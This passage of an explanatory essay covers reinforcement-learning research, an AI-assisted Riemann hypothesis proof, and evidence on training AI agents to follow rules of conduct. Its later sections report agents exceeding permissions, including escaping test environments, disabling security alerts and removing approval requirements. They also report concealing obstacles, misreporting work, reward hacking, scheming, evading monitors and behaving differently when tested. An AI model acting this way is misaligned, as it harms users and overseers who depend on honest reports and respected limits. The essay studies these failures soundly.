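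Their results for training without a teacher fit Yue and colleagues' claim less well than the average suggests. This training raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three tests, including from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent on AIME 2025, but lowered a Llama model's from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent on MATH500. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always narrow ability. However, the starting score of 12.2 is suspicious because random guesses would score higher, and part of the improvement may have come from the model learning to finish its answers in the expected form.

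Another proposal is to change what the model sees while it learns. Normally a model solving a puzzle works from a growing record of its own moves. Yuan and Xie instead showed it the current position after each move. With the same learning algorithm, success at Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, rose from 2.5 to 76.1 per cent. At Futoshiki, a number puzzle, it rose from 0.2 to 75.0 per cent. These gains fit the earlier evidence that models fail at long puzzles because they lose track of the position. But somebody has to decide what counts as the position and supply a way of updating it, which is much harder for a legal dispute than for Sokoban.

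### The few decisions that training changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked at where in an answer the improvement comes from. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, training raised first-attempt success from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent.

They then let the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This happened at about 4 per cent of tokens, and it recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement.

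The trained model nearly always began with the word "Alright". Making the untrained model start with that word, without any other help, recovered 35 per cent of the improvement. Since one word is unlikely to teach any mathematics, it probably leads the model to imitate text in which the writer works carefully through a problem, much as a good prompt did for GPT-3.

Most of the remaining improvement came from later choices, and simple rules could not reproduce it. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the untrained model to write "Wait" at certain kinds of places cut its success to 4.48 per cent. About three-quarters of the borrowed choices that the researchers examined were ordinary changes of wording. The training seems to have made the model better at choosing what to write at particular moments, rather than just giving it a habit of style. The trained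 model chose about four per cent of the tokens, which came to some 250 in an average answer of 6,217, and each choice affected what came after it.

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.26% | 61.64% |
| After training | 19.77% | 61.40% |
| Before training, with borrowed choices | 18.98% | 67.50% |

These figures come from a separate, larger run. The first two rows repeat the pattern Yue and colleagues described, with the trained model's lead gone by 256 attempts. The third row suggests that the useful choices can be separated from the loss of variety that usually comes with them. Zhang and colleagues caution that the advantage over the untrained model could be due to chance and that the combination runs two models at every token. They don't claim that it reaches solutions the untrained model never could.

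### Does one success in thousands count as an ability?

Researchers in this dispute come close to saying that a base model can solve a kind of problem if it succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, though nobody would say this of a pupil. What they mean by "can" depends on their purpose.

A model that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts can still be useful if a program can recognise a correct result. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, each solution costs about two dollars, which is cheap for a hard proof but expensive for a school exercise. With the same model but no way to check the results, the user can't tell which of the 2,000 answers is correct.

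Anyone deciding whether training taught the model anything should compare its success rate with chance. In 1,000 attempts, random guessing would produce about one correct AIME answer, but one correct 200-line program is evidence of a great deal of knowledge, because there are so many more ways to get a program wrong. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually contain the solution given an astronomical number of attempts, and they defend their conclusion by keeping to a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

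A rare success is reasonable evidence that a model has most of what a solution requires, provided that the success rate is far above chance and the working is sound. But raising that rate from one in 1,000 to nine in ten may require the model to learn when to use each thing it knows, and we would normally count acquiring that judgement as learning in a person. Excess description length could in principle measure how much the model learned, but it has not yet been defined for reinforcement learning. Evidence from small models suggests that short reinforcement learning mostly adds reliability, while longer or assisted training sometimes makes new problems solvable. Calling the gain in reliability "only elicitation" is accurate under Li and Liu's definition, but it understates the practical difference.

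### From FrontierMath to research mathematics

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights. Over the same period, the largest commercial systems moved from school competition problems to research problems.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had issued a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent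 of all FrontierMath problems. But corrections alone could not produce a rise of that size.

A model can reach the correct answer to such a problem by guessing or through an argument with a gap in it. Research mathematicians have to supply a proof, often with no known answer to check it against. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), published on 6 October, moved closer to that kind of work with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which proofs are written as code that a computer can check line by line. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. The number of manuscripts is impressive, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems the model attempted.

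The most famous result came six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. If they do, the count of prime numbers up to any size stays close to a known estimate. Computers can test any number of these points, but that can't prove that all of them lie on the line.

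Few people had expected a proof so soon. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected one in about 2035, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The newsletter quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying, 35 days before the announcement, that the problem needed "something beyond current AI" and might be solved around 2050. A language model helped to prove the result, which challenges the claim that such models can only recombine known solutions to known problems.

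### What the checkers established

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how anyone can trust code that no person could read. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed logical rules. It works differently from a language model, so Claude's tendency to write plausible mistakes doesn't affect the checking. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

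On 21 November, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, they say they checked the formulation of the problem, whether the code compiled, whether the theorem it proved was the expected one, and whether the proof was valid. The check on the theorem matters because even a flawless proof of a slightly weaker statement would not prove the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, and the certifiers found that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

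unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports the separate checks of Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. All 175,187 modules of the code compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in an unproved assumption. Mint (2026) adds that the certifiers worked on an exported copy of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files. Two of their checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

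The certified result also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not imply doubt about the proof.

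### Who did what, and what is undisclosed

The Lean code doesn't show who had which idea. The main source for that is Alpöge's own note, which thezvi quotes at length. Alpöge started from a related problem, solved long ago, in which number systems built from polynomials replace the whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on counting repeated zeros, which have no obvious counterpart in the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge writes that he had himself and Claude combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right corresponding situation. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps. His example is a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link in the chain stands in for one repetition of a zero, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be.

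By this account, the human contribution was substantial and came mostly at the beginning. Alpöge had the training to recognise a promising analogy and to see that Claude's suggestions were good. He also says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he published the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the collaboration lasted about six weeks. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method, so the work also drew on a rival company's research.

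Alpöge's account of who deserves the credit is believable, but it comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes the model. According to Mint, he asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could make the announcement, because the company was about to go public. None of this affects the certification, which does not depend on where the proof came from.

Outsiders also know little about the search. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, says that Anthropic has not released the full logs and that the number of failed strategies must have been vast. menow.fr adds that the documents contain no procedure that someone with a Claude subscription could repeat. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate a success rate. Another mathematician using the same model might succeed most of the time, or this might have been the one success among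 a thousand projects.

Without the logs, the proof also can't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning. That would require knowing whether Claude's base model could have produced the decisive steps in a reasonable number of attempts, which nobody outside Anthropic can test. The checker, Lean, may also have contributed much to the search. It can confirm each stage as a separate lemma, which allows the kind of step-by-step search that Li and Liu count as discovery. A system can therefore find a proof that its language model would almost never write in one go. For judging what such systems can do in practice, it hardly matters whether the ability is in the model's weights or in the combination of model and checker.

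### Mathematicians' objections

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the results of 2026, even those who accepted the results as correct. De Toffoli and Duede give several reasons in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Young mathematicians worry about whether they will have a profession. AI companies announced breakthroughs before mathematicians had reviewed them. Many people also think the companies ignored the Leiden Declaration, guidelines on AI in mathematics that an interdisciplinary group drew up in June 2026, which call for open science and human authorship. The September announcement of a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, had already led to a heated dispute over how much credit belonged to human mathematicians.

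Their own objection is that seventeen million lines of code don't give human readers what a traditional proof does. A traditional proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Readers can also, in principle, go through it themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true. With the code, they have to trust the people and programs that did the checking.

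This describes what is missing well, but "empty" is too strong. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs as a gold standard for certainty and routinely trust one another about work outside their own fields. The hypothesis is now a theorem that others can build on, regardless of who understands it. What is missing may also come later. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explanation of the methods.

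The objection identifies two different tasks. Claude and Alpöge succeeded at the first, producing an argument that Lean accepts, which has an exact scoring rule. The second, helping mathematicians understand why the hypothesis is true, has no such rule, and nobody had finished it by late November. Critics are right that AI has not yet done the second, but that is not a reason to discount the first.

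### Tasks without a checker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued after the announcement that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That includes much of programming and, as he stresses, parts of AI research. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how quick and trustworthy the test is.

The speed of checking affects how many attempts are possible. If a check takes one second, a thousand computers can check a million attempts in 17 minutes. If each check is a week-long experiment, a thousand laboratories would need about 19 years to check the same number. Neuroskeptic, a neuroscientist, argues that a mathematician can build with complete confidence on a lemma that Lean has verified, whereas a biologist can never have perfect confidence in data, and that a lack of proofs rarely holds biology back. Physics may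 benefit sooner, since getting the mathematics right is a large part of the work.

An unreliable checker does the most harm when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 99 per cent of the accepted answers are correct, and training works well. If it is right once in 1,000 attempts, only about 9 per cent of the accepted answers are correct, and training mostly teaches the model to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. An approximate checker, such as a panel of raters or another language model, can therefore be good enough to make an existing ability more reliable but useless for discovering a new one.

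Even with a perfect checker, training improves only what the checker marks. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. They cut its written reasoning short at different points and made it answer at once. If the probability of its answer hardly changed, the reasoning had contributed little. Accuracy generally improved with training, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the reasoning came to matter less than before. On 17, it also became less useful to a separate model trying to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Training that makes answers more accurate might therefore also make it harder to check how the model reached them.

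Yu and colleagues could largely fix this by first fine-tuning the model on a few good examples, or by adding rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and makes sense by itself. The added rewards worked because the researchers had found a way to score both qualities numerically. The complaints office would need a similar formula for whether a reply letter is fair to the customer. A model trained on a poor formula would learn to write letters that score well but treat people badly.

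## Teaching rules of conduct, 2022–2026

Suppose the complaints office replaces its sorting model with an agent, a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps. The agent may read complaints and draft replies, but only a clerk may send a letter or pay a refund. The agent's rules of conduct include staying within the permissions it was given, saying when it doesn't know, and reporting truthfully what it did. It may break these rules even if it sorts complaints perfectly. Developers have trained models to follow such rules since at least InstructGPT in 2022.

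### Why a rule is harder to teach than a skill

One success can be enough when a model is using a skill. A mathematician whose model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts can discard the other 999. A rule of conduct, however, has to hold every time, because some breaches can't be undone. An office may never recover a refund that its agent wrongly paid, for example. Small error rates also build up over many tasks. A success rate of 99.9 per cent would be superb for sorting complaints, but an agent that follows a rule at that rate has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 independent tasks without a breach.

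Under the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, reward training can also make bad conduct much rarer but never quite remove it. Suppose the agent at first oversteps on 30 per cent of some kind of task, and the reward and penalty are the same as in the earlier complaint-sorting example. Training then divides the odds of overstepping by about 148, which lowers the rate to 0.3 per cent. An office with 1,000 such tasks a day would still see about three breaches a day.

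Testing also cannot confirm that the rate is zero. If a developer runs n independent tests and sees no breach, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, or 0.6 per cent for 500 tests. This bound assumes that the tests resemble the real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, and that developers have to rely on proxies.

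The training signal is a proxy as well. A program can count closed complaints, but whether the agent stayed within its authority depends on what the clerk meant. Suppose that overstepping raises the chance of finishing a task from 60 to 90 per cent, that a finished task earns 1 point, and that the grader notices overstepping with probability d and deducts c points for it. Overstepping then pays whenever

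0.9 − d·c > 0.6

or d·c < 0.3. If the grader notices one case in twenty, the deduction has to exceed 6 points. When graders sometimes flag innocent actions too, a deduction that large may produce an agent that stops to ask about everything. It also gives the model as much reason to go unnoticed as to obey.

### Saying "I don't know"

Researchers understand honesty about ignorance better than most rules of conduct, partly because factual questions have an answer key. When someone asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why training produces such hallucinations, or confident, plausible falsehoods, and why later training does not remove them.

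Their account of pre-training compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a collection that is half true statements and half errors. Any base model can sort it: one counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (small terms)

The small terms depend on how many possible errors there are for each valid statement and on how well the model's probabilities match the text. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the first term is tiny. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a person's date cannot work it out. For such facts, a base model's hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear only once, the model should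 get at least 20 per cent wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

This does not prove that language models must hallucinate. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, although it is useless as a model of text. Whether a finished model guesses or abstains depends on later training.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong one or an "I don't know". If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing always pays. Now let a wrong answer cost c points. Answering pays only if

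p − c(1 − p) > 0, that is, p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident. The threshold is 50 per cent with a penalty of 1, and 90 per cent with a penalty of 9.

Take two models that both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25 per cent chance on each of the other 40:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | Score if it costs 3 |
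|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues describe a similar pair of models and note that the one that guesses does better under the scoring that most current tests use. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by those scores will keep the one that guesses.

The same thing can happen when a model is trained on questions with checkable answers. Suppose that in 16 attempts at a question the model says "I don't know" 12 times, guesses wrongly 3 times and guesses rightly once. If only the right answer earns a point, its advantage is 3.87, and the other 15 attempts all get −0.26. Training then makes guessing more likely and treats an honest "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the advantages become 1.22 for the right guess, 0.41 for each "I don't know"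 and −2.04 for each wrong guess, so training on the same attempts teaches the model to abstain.

Part of what looks like a limit of language models therefore comes from the grading, which people can change. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, arguing that a few extra tests for hallucination cannot outweigh the many that penalize uncertainty.

The limit also depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, a model that is 80 per cent sure but right only 60 per cent of the time will answer, and it will lose 0.6 points per question on average. Training could improve the match, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are correct. Somebody also has to choose the penalty. The office might accept a guess about a complaint's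 category, which a clerk will check, but not about the size of a refund.

### How conduct carries over to new situations

There is no set of correct answers for what a model may do, so developers train it on examples and hope that the conduct carries over to other situations. It does, but not always in the way they want. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards, the model's answers on other subjects sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model almost never did.

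In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the broad change in conduct did not appear. The original model had apparently learned more about what sort of assistant would slip flaws into code than about code itself. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its other bad conduct also appeared only with that phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have missed it. The 20 per cent figure comes from a handful of questions and is weak evidence about ordinary use, but the experiment shows that a developer who trains one habit may change others without noticing.

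*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) concludes that safety training generalises less broadly than a model's abilities. Its evidence comes from testing one small open model on 70 prompts, which is weak support for such a general claim.

There is better evidence on the other side. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model in September, compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

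| How often the model… | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| looked for a way past a warning or an access block | 64% | 19% |
| attacked an out-of-bounds target during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| did so with written rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

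OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model cannot have practised on them. The third test used decoy targets. OpenAI built no training environments with such decoys specifically to prepare Astra for it, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they came up in other tasks. Good conduct had therefore spread to unfamiliar situations, just as bad conduct did in Betley and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it made the tests deliberately difficult and switched off the usual safeguards, so the rates do not reflect ordinary use. The results still show that conduct training can work beyond the cases it covers, but Astra looked for a way past warnings about one time in five, too often to say that it has learned to respect them.

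The last two rows of the table separate the effect of teaching from that of instruction. Written rules in the prompt cut Sol's rate by more than half, and its unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. Sol could often follow the rules but did not apply them unprompted. The same text made little difference to Astra, presumably because training had already produced most of the improvement that the text could.

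The models' honesty about their work also improved. When OpenAI gave them a task that needed an unavailable search tool, Sol failed to mention in its final message that the tool was missing ten times as often as Astra did. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to tempt models into false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

A further success came in August 2026, when Anthropic reported that its automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research themselves, had mitigated all ten of the failures of conduct they were assigned. This is strong evidence against the idea that particular bad behaviors are hard to train away. But people first had to identify the ten failures, and a rule of conduct must also cover failures nobody has found yet.

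### Tests that a model recognises

All these figures come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half its tests, the measured rate will be 0.5 per cent. If the next version recognises 95 per cent of them, the measured rate will fall tenfold, to 0.05 per cent, even though the agent breaks the rule just as often in real tasks.

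In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against scheming, or pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They taught the models to reason about written principles, such as taking no covert actions, before acting. Covert actions included secretly breaking a rule and withholding important information. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

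The trained models also wrote more often that they were probably in a test. When the researchers increased the awareness of testing in the models' reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions, and when they reduced it, the models took more. Some of the thirtyfold drop may therefore come from recognising tests, though the experiment doesn't show exactly how much. It would be wrong to attribute the whole drop to this, because the models also applied principles they had learned in training.

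The same difficulty arises with Astra. Apollo gave it a simulated research task in which it had a motive to falsify data. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being in a test in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo, which had only a few days with the model, therefore does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's conduct in either direction.

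OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by testing the models on real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model continue from the same point, with another model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor looked for serious misconduct, defined as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks and Sol in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

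So the improvement probably doesn't come only from models recognizing that they are being tested, although the check catches this awareness only when a model writes it down. But if the rate of 34 in 54,218 held in an office, a team that gave the agent 1,000 tasks would have a 47 per cent chance of at least one serious breach.

Test awareness can make a model look worse than it is. In an OpenAI study of warnings, models that often reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might try to get past an obstacle that it takes for part of a puzzle, but leave a real obstacle alone. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so test results can help a developer choose between two models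 even when they are a poor estimate of how often either will misbehave.

### Agents that exceeded their permissions

The evidence from 2026 includes real incidents as well as estimates. In June, thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, interpreted Sol's system card as evidence of an "overeager willingness" to override users' restrictions. That summer, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that Astra was not involved and that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks. OpenAI used the pause to improve the isolation of its training systems and strengthen both its conduct training and the thresholds models must meet. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page also lists findings about unauthorised activity by its models that affected Australian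 government websites.

Other cases were more ordinary. One user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent took this to include automatic security alerts and disabled them. In the Codex simulation, a user asked Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour to look after failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in three connected systems and turned off the approval requirement for its actions.

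Neither agent necessarily had any aim beyond finishing the job. OpenAI attributes most such misconduct in coding to eagerness to complete the task and to reading instructions too permissively, treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In the complaints office, such an agent might pay a refund because the clerk asked it to "resolve" a complaint and did not mention money.

An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute supports this explanation. The institute put Astra in simulated security challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When one clearer sentence ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. But nobody can write such a sentence for every action an agent might take.

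The institute also examined Astra's reasoning in a set of runs where breaches were especially likely. The reasoning addressed the limits of the task in every run, yet Astra often broke them anyway. It also often requested permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The model could evidently represent the rule but did not reliably act on it. But its reasoning also frequently raised the possibility that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected the model's actions.

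### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and how it described its work to the user.

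Jain also spoke of a trade-off. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the new model had overcome an earlier problem of "laziness". OpenAI has not said that fixing the laziness caused the overstepping, but a link would not be surprising, because a model that gives up less easily will also meet more obstacles that it should not get past. In the earlier calculation, doubling the reward for a finished task doubles the deduction needed to outweigh the gain from overstepping, so a developer who raises only the reward is training the agent to overstep.

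OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, so it evidently considered the faults correctable. The decision shows that good conduct in one version does not automatically carry over to the next, even when the developer knows which faults to look for. It also shows that OpenAI's tests could detect the decline before customers did.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. By then, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had also paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

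OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model conceals obstacles that kept it from completing a task. If an agent cannot open 12 of 200 complaint files and then reports that it has reviewed the complaints, the clerk has no reason to check the missing 12. According to the card's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

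After holding back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, OpenAI released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one form of honest reporting. The November model had slipped on the same rule that had caused trouble in September. The two decisions are not necessarily inconsistent, because the summary compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 and doesn't show how far it improved on GPT-6.1.

thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve and the work becomes more demanding. The second half of the argument is sound: an agent that handles more tasks, with wider access, needs a lower rate of breaches just to cause the same number of them. The first half is less certain, given OpenAI's finding that some models respect warnings more often in real use than in tests.

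Outside testers have found large differences between developers. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company that funds its own public assessments, measured reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives a rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, the lowest of all the models tested. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. Recognising that it was being tested may have helped Astra here too. Still, such a large gap between systems of the same general kind makes it much more likely that reward hacking depends on how each developer trains its models than that it is inherent in language models.

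## Language models at work, 2025–2026

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do its job badly. If a clerk in the complaints office has to check everything the agent does, it is still a tool. To replace the clerk, its work has to be good enough without the check, which is a much higher standard, partly because small errors add up over a long job.

### How errors add up

Suppose a complicated complaint takes an agent 100 steps, such as opening files, looking up payments and filling in forms. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting all 100 steps right is only 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would be 90 per cent. An agent could get the same improvement by noticing and correcting nine out of ten of its mistakes, so the 37 per cent figure applies only to agents that can't correct their own work.

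The clerk can also do the repairs. Say a job takes the clerk T minutes, the agent gets it right with probability p, and checking the result takes c minutes. If the clerk redoes every failed job from scratch, using the agent takes c + (1 − p)T minutes on average, which saves time whenever

c < pT

If an agent gets a one-hour job right half the time, using it saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than 30 minutes. Such an agent can therefore be a good tool, even though it is too unreliable to work unsupervised.

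### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI agents, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

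METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. The horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than how long an agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The hired professionals don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.

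The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be h × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about a third of h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

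Ord's model was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on its original tasks. From that figure, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

### What uneven difficulty may explain

One possible explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. Suppose the agent almost never fails on half the tasks, and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the rest. Its overall success rate would be 80 per cent at 27 minutes and 50 per cent at 289 minutes, matching both of Opus 4.5's horizons, even though the risk of failure on each task is constant over time. METR has seen a similar, though less neat, split in real tasks. In six runs of each task lasting 90 minutes to three hours,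 GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50 per cent chance of success, all six would have had the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks.

Ord had mentioned uneven difficulty in a footnote. In February 2026, however, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for a different reason. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

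S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

where s sets the time scale and k determines how the risk changes. If k is 1, the risk is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. Even this curve doesn't fully account for Opus 4.5:

| Starting from a 50% horizon of 289 minutes | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
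| Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
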